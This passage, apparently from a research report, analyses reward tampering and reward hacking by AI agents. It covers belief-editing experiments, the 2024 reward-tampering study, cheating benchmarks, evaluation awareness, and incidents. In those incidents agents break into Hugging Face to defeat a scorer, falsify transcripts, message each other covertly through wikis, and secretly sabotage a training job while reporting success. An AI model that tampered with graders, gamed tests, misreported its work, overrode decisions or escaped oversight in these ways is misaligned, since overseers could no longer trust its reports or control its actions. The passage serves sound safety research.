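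The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
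|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

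The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before the researchers fine-tuned it, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty was measurable but depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

### How far to trust the grader gap

To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. But on the other three coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

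Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check by supplying two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately judged that its gpt-oss model had absorbed the cheating more deeply than the Kimi model.

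Højmark and colleagues call these models reward hackers, but both had learned to edit the files containing the tests that scored them during training. Under Everitt and colleagues' distinction, this is tampering with the inputs to the reward. Models rewarded for this crude tampering were also more willing to follow the grader on matters as trivial as Python style. The experiment did not test the reverse, so it does not establish that a model with a large grader gap will start editing test files.

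The method has other weak points. Most reported rates come from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other, but the repetitions shared most of their documents. A small gap may mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or that it failed to recall what it had read. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. A more capable model might notice that its belief was planted and hide its real preferences.

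Each method therefore covers a weakness of another. A model's written reasoning can show which grader it has in mind, but not the thoughts it leaves unwritten. Activation tools can detect unwritten awareness of a grader, but they may misread it, and detecting it does not show whether it affects the model's actions. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader does show this, but only for the choices researchers test and only if the model adopts the new belief.

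### From wanting a score to changing the scorer

A model can try hard to score well without ever trying to alter the scoring process. It may find that doing the task is the easiest way to earn reward, never consider that the grader could be changed, or expect a penalty for interfering. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a similar model might leave its reward code alone if it believed the grader punished tampering.

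That restraint would be fragile, because successful tampering could also remove the penalty. The grader gap measures whether a model follows its current grader's preferences, but provides little evidence of whether it would replace that grader with a more generous one. Only a test that gives the model a chance to do so can settle this. Tampering wouldn't prove that a model seeks reward either, since it could loosen a successor's grader without seeking any reward for itself.

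Findings on training checkpoints also may not carry over to the assistants that developers release. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expected safety training to strengthen the influence of OpenAI's leadership on the model, and was not surprised that the model favored the grader over a leadership described as having strong views on quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training may instead teach a reward-seeker what graders want in the situations the training covers, while leaving its underlying aim intact. Their study did not measure how safety training affects the grader gap, so it does not show which view is right. It also covers only one training run of a model that is now well behind the best.

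Even a checkpoint that seeks reward may not hold that aim for long. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses a model that reasoned extensively about reward when it entered alignment training, but doubts that the model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it could not yet carry out long tasks. This reason for doubt weakens as models become able to complete longer tasks.

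### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness complicates every test of whether a model would tamper with its reward, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently than it would in training or deployment. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell real usage records from synthetic recreations of the same tasks. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

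According to the same article, Anthropic said this awareness did not affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card gives a more cautious account. When researchers suppressed activations associated with being tested, the model more often deceived people without being asked to, left out important information and cooperated with misuse. Suppressing unrelated concepts had a similar but smaller effect, and the intervention made the model's output worse in general, so probably only part of the change came from the loss of evaluation awareness.

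Nobody has a dependable way to measure this awareness. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the activation tool, simpler measurements of activations, and the model's stated estimate of how likely a conversation was to be a test. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations looked most like tests.

All three measures did rise as scenarios looked more suspicious. This complicates research on tampering, because a task in which a model finds its own reward code unguarded and editable is inherently suspicious. A model that recognises the set-up might leave the code alone to pass the test, or edit it because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

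Of the scenarios Anthropic has tried so far, those built from records of its employees' real sessions with coding agents produced the least evaluation awareness. These sessions include the kind of internal work where a model could interfere with a successor's training. The scenarios looked much like real work on the simpler activation measurements, but the activation tool and the model's own answers still showed them to be more test-like than real work.

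## Testing whether a model tampers when it has the chance

The most direct way to learn whether a model would alter its scoring process is to let it try. Researchers give the model a task in a sandbox, with write access to something that looks like its reward code or its tests. They also give it an incentive to raise its score, for example by making the task impossible to finish honestly. Then they repeat the experiment many times and count how often the model makes the edit, how often it gets past any check, and how often it tells the user what it did.

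For the agent that converts dates, the researchers could add a test that contradicts one of the existing twenty and leave the test file editable. No function can then pass every test without cheating. The agent should report the contradiction, and if it quietly deletes a test instead, it has tampered. The researchers also need a control, such as the same agent with tests that it can pass. If the agent edits the file just as often in the control, it probably wasn't doing so to raise its score.

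*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching such behaviour on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The three methods were running extra tests the agents had not seen, having a language model judge the work, and checking the test files for edits. The language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. Checking for edits is the most direct way to detect tampering with tests, but it cannot show why an agent made the change. That question became the main point of dispute over the first experiment to demonstrate reward tampering of this kind.

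### The 2024 experiment

In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Carson Denison tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. They trained models of the Claude 2 generation in a sequence of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating. At first, a model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete. The researchers told the models that they were in training and gave them a hidden scratchpad where they could plan without oversight.

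The last environment was only for testing. The user asked how many training episodes there had been, and the model could search a folder for the answer. One file contained a reward function that always returned −10. Another checked that the function still returned −10 for a sample conversation. A model could tamper by rewriting the first file. To avoid detection, it also had to alter the check or write a function that still returned −10 for the sample.

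Anthropic reports that the model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in 7. A control model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Since the researchers never trained any model in the final environment, the tampering must have come from what the model learned in the earlier ones.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Adding a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference. Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced both the tampering and the cover-ups, but the retrained model still tampered sometimes, while the control never did. A developer who trains away flattery therefore cannot assume that any related tendency to tamper has gone too.

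Later work supports the idea that mild cheating can lead to worse. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 model-written tasks whose prompts explain how the reward will be calculated. A model fine-tuned on hacks that did minor harm also hacked successfully much more often on tasks where the harm was serious. None of these hacks changed the scoring process, so the result supports only part of the 2024 finding.

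### The dispute over the transcripts

A reader who went through the 2024 transcripts objected that most of the 45 cases did not look like attempts to get more reward. A reward function that always returns −10 is useless for training. Typically, the model noticed this, concluded that the code was broken and tried to fix it, often telling the user what it had done. The reader also found the scenario incoherent. The researchers had told the model that its reward came from a preference model trained to predict human ratings, but the reward file didn't use one. The episode count the user wanted wasn't in the folder either.

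A second reader examined 25 of the 48 transcripts in which the reward was above −10 but not zero, a slightly different selection from the official 45. The reader judged that the model had a bad motive in 14 of them, and that in 6 it was fairly clearly malign and did not reveal the edit. The reader therefore suggested cutting the reported rate to a half or a quarter of its value.

One of the researchers replied that the user had asked only for a number, so rewriting the reward file and its tests was objectionable whatever reason the model gave. Training might also have produced the innocent explanations, because a preference model had scored the model's earlier answers and may have rewarded plausible excuses. The second reader doubted this at first but found it more likely after reading more examples. The researchers agreed that the scenario was artificial and that their paper should have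 described the innocent-looking cases. They added a discussion of those cases and published the seven transcripts in which the model also defeated the check, noting that in several the model seemed to be honestly attempting the task.

The objection weakens the experiment as evidence that the model wants reward. An honest repair is not tampering, so the true rate of tampering is probably closer to the second reader's estimate than to the published one. But confusion alone cannot explain the edits, because the control model never made one. Training in the earlier environments must have made the model more willing to rewrite reward code it hadn't been asked to touch, even if it often did so with good intentions.

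### How to read a count of rare events

The 45 cases amount to a rate of 0.14% per trial. If p is the rate and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in n trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model tampers in 0.14% of trials, an evaluator who runs 1,000 trials has about a 25% chance of seeing no tampering. With only 100 trials, that chance rises to about 87%.

The true rate may be above zero even when a test finds no cases. The 95% upper limit on that rate is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no cases in n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. For large n, this is about 3/n. The control model had no cases in 100,000 trials, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.003% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run with a million such opportunities would contain about thirty attempts. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials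 with no cases.

| Result | Observed rate | Rates compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cases in 32,768 trials | 0.14% | 0.10% to 0.18% |
| 7 cases in 32,768 trials | 0.02% | 0.009% to 0.044% |
| No cases in 100,000 trials | 0 | up to 0.003% |
| No cases in 20 trials | 0 | up to 14% |

The harsher correction for the dispute over motives cuts the published rate to a quarter, or about 0.034%. That is still more than ten times the upper limit for the control model. The correction also matters little for a developer who accidentally leaves reward code accessible to a model in training. Over 100,000 episodes, the model would tamper about 137 times at the published rate and 34 times at a quarter of it, and either number could be enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

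But the ranges cover only chance variation within one scenario. The 32,768 trials repeated a single test, so they give a precise rate for that folder and that question, but almost no information about how the rate would change with a more realistic reward file. An evaluator would learn far more from running a hundred scenarios with 300 trials each, which would take about the same amount of computing.

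The formula also fails when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

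The effect also outlasted the original task. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Vaid's agents gamed an automatic check but may not have rewritten it. If tampering spreads the same way, though, one case among agents that share their work could lead to dozens more, and the tampering rate measured in agents working alone would be far too low an estimate for agents working together.

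### Cheating that develops during training

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to hack rewards, then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training that they knew were hackable. The model learned the hacks and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about how to fake good behaviour.

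One of the tests involved something close to tampering. The researchers asked the model, working as a coding agent, to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage the tool. Ordinary safety training in conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. A simpler remedy, telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in that setting, worked better. The model still hacked but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere, which suggests that the harm came partly from the model learning to do something it understood to be forbidden. The researchers had chosen hackable environments and taught the model about hacks in advance, so the 12% is not an estimate for any released assistant.

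Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, looked for harmful behaviour that the reward did not encourage. They trained eight small open models to solve programming problems, rewarding code that passed the tests. The system prompt included background information, for example that a file recorded the model's accuracy and that the developers might abandon a model that performed poorly. The training system ran the model's code, so a model could falsify the file by adding a line to an otherwise normal answer.

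Given only this kind of background and no hint about what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average risk score of 74.4% across ten kinds of harm. It falsified recorded results in 75% of the relevant runs and altered source code in 42%. Three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off falsified results in 67% to 100% of runs but never altered the code. Each percentage for falsifying results or altering code comes from just four scenarios, each run three times. The reward still came from the programming tests, so changing the accuracy file was evaluation tampering.

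The scores can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.14% from 2024, because Zhang and colleagues counted a whole training run as risky if it contained one harmful answer. If a run produced 2,000 answers and each had a 0.07% chance of being harmful, the run would have a 74% chance of being counted as risky. The two results could therefore reflect similar rates per answer, although the models and temptations were different.

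Reasoning models looked much less safe when Zhang and colleagues ran them as agents. With the background in the system prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored only 3.3% and 5.8% when they reasoned before answering, apparently because they concentrated on the programming problem and ignored the rest. The researchers then moved the background into a file called important_msg.txt, next to the problem file. The agents had to search the folder and read its files, and their scores rose to 84.2% and 69.2%. The filename was a strong hint to act on the file's contents, but a model can still pass a tampering test just because it hasn't paid attention to the opportunity.

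*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) examines a similar problem in a much simpler setting. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, for language models. In some of the games, the agent earns an observed reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they want. In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water plants but can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Using the bucket tampers with the inputs to the reward, as Everitt and colleagues' agent did when it stuck fake diamonds over its camera.

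The models saw the grid and the available moves but weren't told the goal. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, out of possible totals of about 55 and 15. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both, so its observed reward wasn't inflated. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with tampering, but a model that doesn't know it should be watering plants might use the bucket without intending to fool anyone.

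Çağatan and Zhao tested how much the missing goal mattered in Boat Race, where an agent can collect points by stepping back and forth on one tile instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons before acting, scored 48 without this instruction, so the missing goal explains about half of the gap between the two models. In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score for not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

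They also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on four of the games. Before training, the models did badly on both observed reward and hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race, while their hidden score stayed near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this failure but did not prevent it, and more detailed feedback on individual steps made no difference. The study shows that training can make models exploit a flawed reward more, but not whether it makes them tamper more, because Tomato Watering was not among the four games.

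### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

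*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

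| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, and some developers have clearly improved from one model to the next. Small differences near the top are much weaker evidence. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and one that cheated in only one of that scenario's five runs would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

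Gray Swan counts several kinds of cheating together, so GPT-6.2 Astra tampered with a scorer in at most 0.8% of these runs, and may never have done so. But the benchmark is not designed to find very rare behaviour. A model that tampered at the 2024 rate would score almost the same as one that never did. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

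Other tests give very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 older models on longer tasks in which an agent could skip checks, infer answers from surrounding files or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models cheat far more on cybersecurity tasks, perhaps because these tasks train and reward the habit of looking for a way around a barrier. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

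*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger study, examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of similar tests found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%. The models and conditions differed, but part of the gap may come from how thoroughly people looked for cheating.

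Instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Kouremetis tried a simple request to solve the tasks legitimately, then a list of forbidden actions with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The stricter prompt reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted away from internet searches and towards probing the systems that ran the test. For an evaluator interested in tampering, that shift may matter more than the overall drop, because an agent that explores the testing system is more likely to find something it can alter.

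### Bait and recognition

A staged test needs bait, but obvious bait can skew the tampering count in either direction. A reward function that always returns −10 looks broken, so a helpful agent may try to fix it, which inflates the count. The count may also be too low if an agent recognises the trap and leaves the function alone.

One of the newest models seems to cheat less when it has reason to suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 had cheated in 34% of attempts. The line explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of trap scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though Gray Swan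 had given the two models identical scores.

Fable 5.2 was also less honest than it first appeared. In several attempts that had looked like false alarms, the model had described its solution using numbers that differed from those in its code. When peralice gave it a task from an established benchmark whose scoring had real flaws, it exploited them. peralice did this work in a couple of days and called it very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single environment. But if the result holds up, a low rate on obvious traps may partly reflect how well a model recognises traps. Tasks with accidental flaws, like the benchmark task, would then be a better test than tasks with planted ones.

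Low cheating rates on ordinary work also don't guarantee restraint in other kinds of tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity evaluations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra is not the version that topped Gray Swan's table, but its successor came out within months, and the comparison is a reason to test for tampering directly instead of inferring its absence from a general cheating score.

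Reports from real use don't rely on staged opportunities to tamper, but they can't show how often models tamper. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 45 as test tampering and 24 as self-modification. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from or how many similar cases went unnoticed. They are mainly useful for finding realistic scenarios to use in future staged tests.

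### Access that customers' assistants lack

Even a perfectly realistic test measures only what a model does once it has access, which a customer's assistant normally lacks. In training, the overall rate of tampering also depends on how often the isolation fails. If one episode in 10,000 exposed the reward code, and the model tampered in 0.14% of those, it would tamper about once in seven million episodes. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the developer knows its own systems, and Zhang and colleagues found that several open-source projects for training models on code used no sandbox.

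A model that a developer's staff use to work on training code has access to that code as part of its work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated this setting. In the scenario, an AI agent has spent two months on a company's research project and has become the project's informal technical lead. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection during training. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post.

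In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the training job, the team would just restart it. It found that the training program would load a file from temporary storage without checking that the file was the approved one. Gemini put a file of zeros there, so the job ran normally but removed nothing. It reported success to the team and admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

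Gemini 3.1 Pro changed or blocked the work without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made one minor secret change. None of the other ten models acted secretly in 200 runs, though all openly overrode the team at least occasionally. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. The agents interfered with how training would change a model's weights, but not with a reward, and they had no score to gain. A test in which a higher score is the only motive would miss this behaviour.

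Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates do not rank models fairly. The other models had 20 clean runs each, but each could still sabotage the work secretly up to 14% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 clean runs for each model, and the result would still apply only to this scenario.

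## Reading the record of real incidents

Unlike a staged test, a real incident happens only once, and investigators have to reconstruct it from whatever logs survive. But nobody created the weakness as a test, so real incidents are the best evidence of what agents do with weaknesses their developers had not noticed.

### Questions to ask

The same five questions apply to any incident:

1. Did it occur in customer use, reinforcement-learning training, evaluation or internal use by staff?
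2. Did the agent aim at a reward, a test score or neither?
3. Did the attempt succeed?
4. Which of the six conditions for reward tampering did it meet?
5. Who noticed, and when?

An attempt's success can depend on luck, so it matters less than it may seem. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 18 incidents from that year. In one, an agent being tested invented people to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. It did no harm only because the maintainer refused.

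Lemieux and Abouzeid also separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. Logs are usually enough to establish the action, but the evidence of motive is mostly what the agent wrote while reasoning. They therefore use words such as "believed" only to describe the content of that writing and make no claim about a mental state. They warn that the record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

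### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone.

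Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents that could not find the intended solution looked for other ways to pass, and some began leaving each other messages in the internal service that supplied their software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

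The agents didn't need to do any of this to pass. Within hours, they had a general method for working out the flags without using the specified weakness, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by another route. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

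The agents divided the work into joint projects, and a single agent with a large budget assigned many of them. Some agents built easier versions of the programs they were meant to break into and tried to substitute them for the originals, but Wijk and colleagues never saw them succeed. Others learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false command outputs, all of them small and obvious tests, and the agents found no way to erase what was already in a transcript. Agents on another project investigated how the scorer ran and found part of the command that started it.

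The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agents targeted the company's private data because it might include records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. By 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest period. These classifiers labelled 97 participants as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but nobody checked the labels carefully.

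Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it regarded this as manipulating a person. These objections rarely stopped any agent. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, 23 days after the first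 alert.

### Why this was evaluation tampering

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure its models' abilities and has not reported using the scores for training. The attempts to alter the target programs, the transcripts and the scorer were therefore attempted evaluation tampering. Submitting a flag obtained by another route would have been closer to reward hacking, because the scorer would have run as OpenAI wrote it. The break-in at Hugging Face did not change any score, but its purpose was to help the agents change one.

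The incident is still relevant to reward tampering, partly because of why the agents escalated. They already had a way to exploit the test, but they targeted its infrastructure because they expected a check on how they had obtained the flag. Developers often add such checks in response to reward hacking in training. If agents can reach a new check or the records it reads, adding it may lead them to switch from reward hacking to reward tampering.

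An agent that wanted to change its reward would need much the same skills. It would have to learn what the grader reads, find a way to alter it, and keep later checks from exposing the change. These agents pursued all three aims over several days and divided the work in a way that let some continue after others had stopped. But they badly misjudged the grader, so they were better at breaking into systems than at understanding how they were graded.

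Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Like a model that inflates a successor's reward, they often gained nothing themselves. But they may have given up less than it seems, because many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag.

The case is weaker evidence about the assistants customers use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and software reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, though a model in training or evaluation may have neither.

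### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysing agents had deliberately misled them.

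METR and Redwood could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact any non-public information. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the published account paraphrases the rest. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its computing credits for free.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate. This affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

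The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how OpenAI responded. The first two questions matter most for reward tampering. The two published accounts also differ on a point directly relevant to tampering. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to falsify a record of commands affected the logs its graders or monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but an evaluator would need to see that record to confirm it.

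### The wiki incident

Nine days after that investigation appeared, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen revealed that OpenAI agents had also been exchanging messages on public wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit. Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on 11 May and began posting lists of links on a dormant German developers' wiki on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when they noticed the moderator deleting pages, they made backup copies. They stopped on 22 June but returned briefly in early July.

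Judging by their messages, the agents appear to have had a time limit on their tasks and to have been leaving each other answers. Willison describes them as models in training, working on web research. If so, the shared answers probably raised the reward they were being trained on. This would be reward hacking rather than tampering, because the agents changed what they could look up and did not alter the grader.

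According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said that such incidents needed more transparency. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that the company had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the wikis before the Hugging Face attack, citing, among other evidence, visits to the German wiki from OpenAI's network just before the activity stopped. Mowshowitz criticises the company for keeping the case out of METR and Redwood's investigation and wants the law to require disclosure of such cases.

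The omission made it harder for outsiders to interpret the July attack. These agents had ordinary search tasks, so agents can make unauthorised contact even when they aren't doing cybersecurity work and their safeguards haven't been switched off. Mowshowitz also traces a naming habit on the July message board to the backup pages on the wiki. If he is right, agents carried the habit from one set of tasks to another, through their weights or through notes that others had left.

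### Agents in OpenAI's training runs

The message board in the package service also began in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access through the service, failed, and left a file there by accident. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May, when agents were also reaching the internet, an internal team noticed some of this activity.

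Unlike the July evaluation, these episodes had a live training signal, and OpenAI later found that this signal had rewarded agents for going beyond the limits set for them. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained the ability to write files into the environment where the original was stored, used that ability to read the library, and copied it exactly. The copy received a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

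This was reward hacking, but it came close to tampering. If the grader compared the agent's work with the library in that environment, the agent may have been able to change an input to its own reward by replacing the library with something trivial to copy. OpenAI does not report that the agent tried this.

In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, which its interface could not set. It took control of the machine, changed the time directly, and again received a positive reward. The post matched the instructions, so a grader that checked only the post would have detected no problem.

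OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that helped produce the research model and found that agents probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model had trained while the message board was available, which probably made it quicker to build a new board in July.

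OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to hide how they had obtained a flag by falsifying their outputs or message logs and by interfering with the evaluator. It describes these attempts while discussing both training and evaluation, and does not specify in which they occurred. The distinction matters because any such attempt in a training episode would have been attempted reward tampering.

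| Condition | ExploitGym evaluation, July | OpenAI's training runs from May |
|---|---|---|
| Live training signal | None reported | Yes |
| A way to change it | Agents could falsify parts of transcripts, but the scorer did not read them | Possibly, in the library task |
| Knowledge | Agents knew of a scorer but misjudged what it checked | Enough to find hidden answers; knowledge of reward code unreported |
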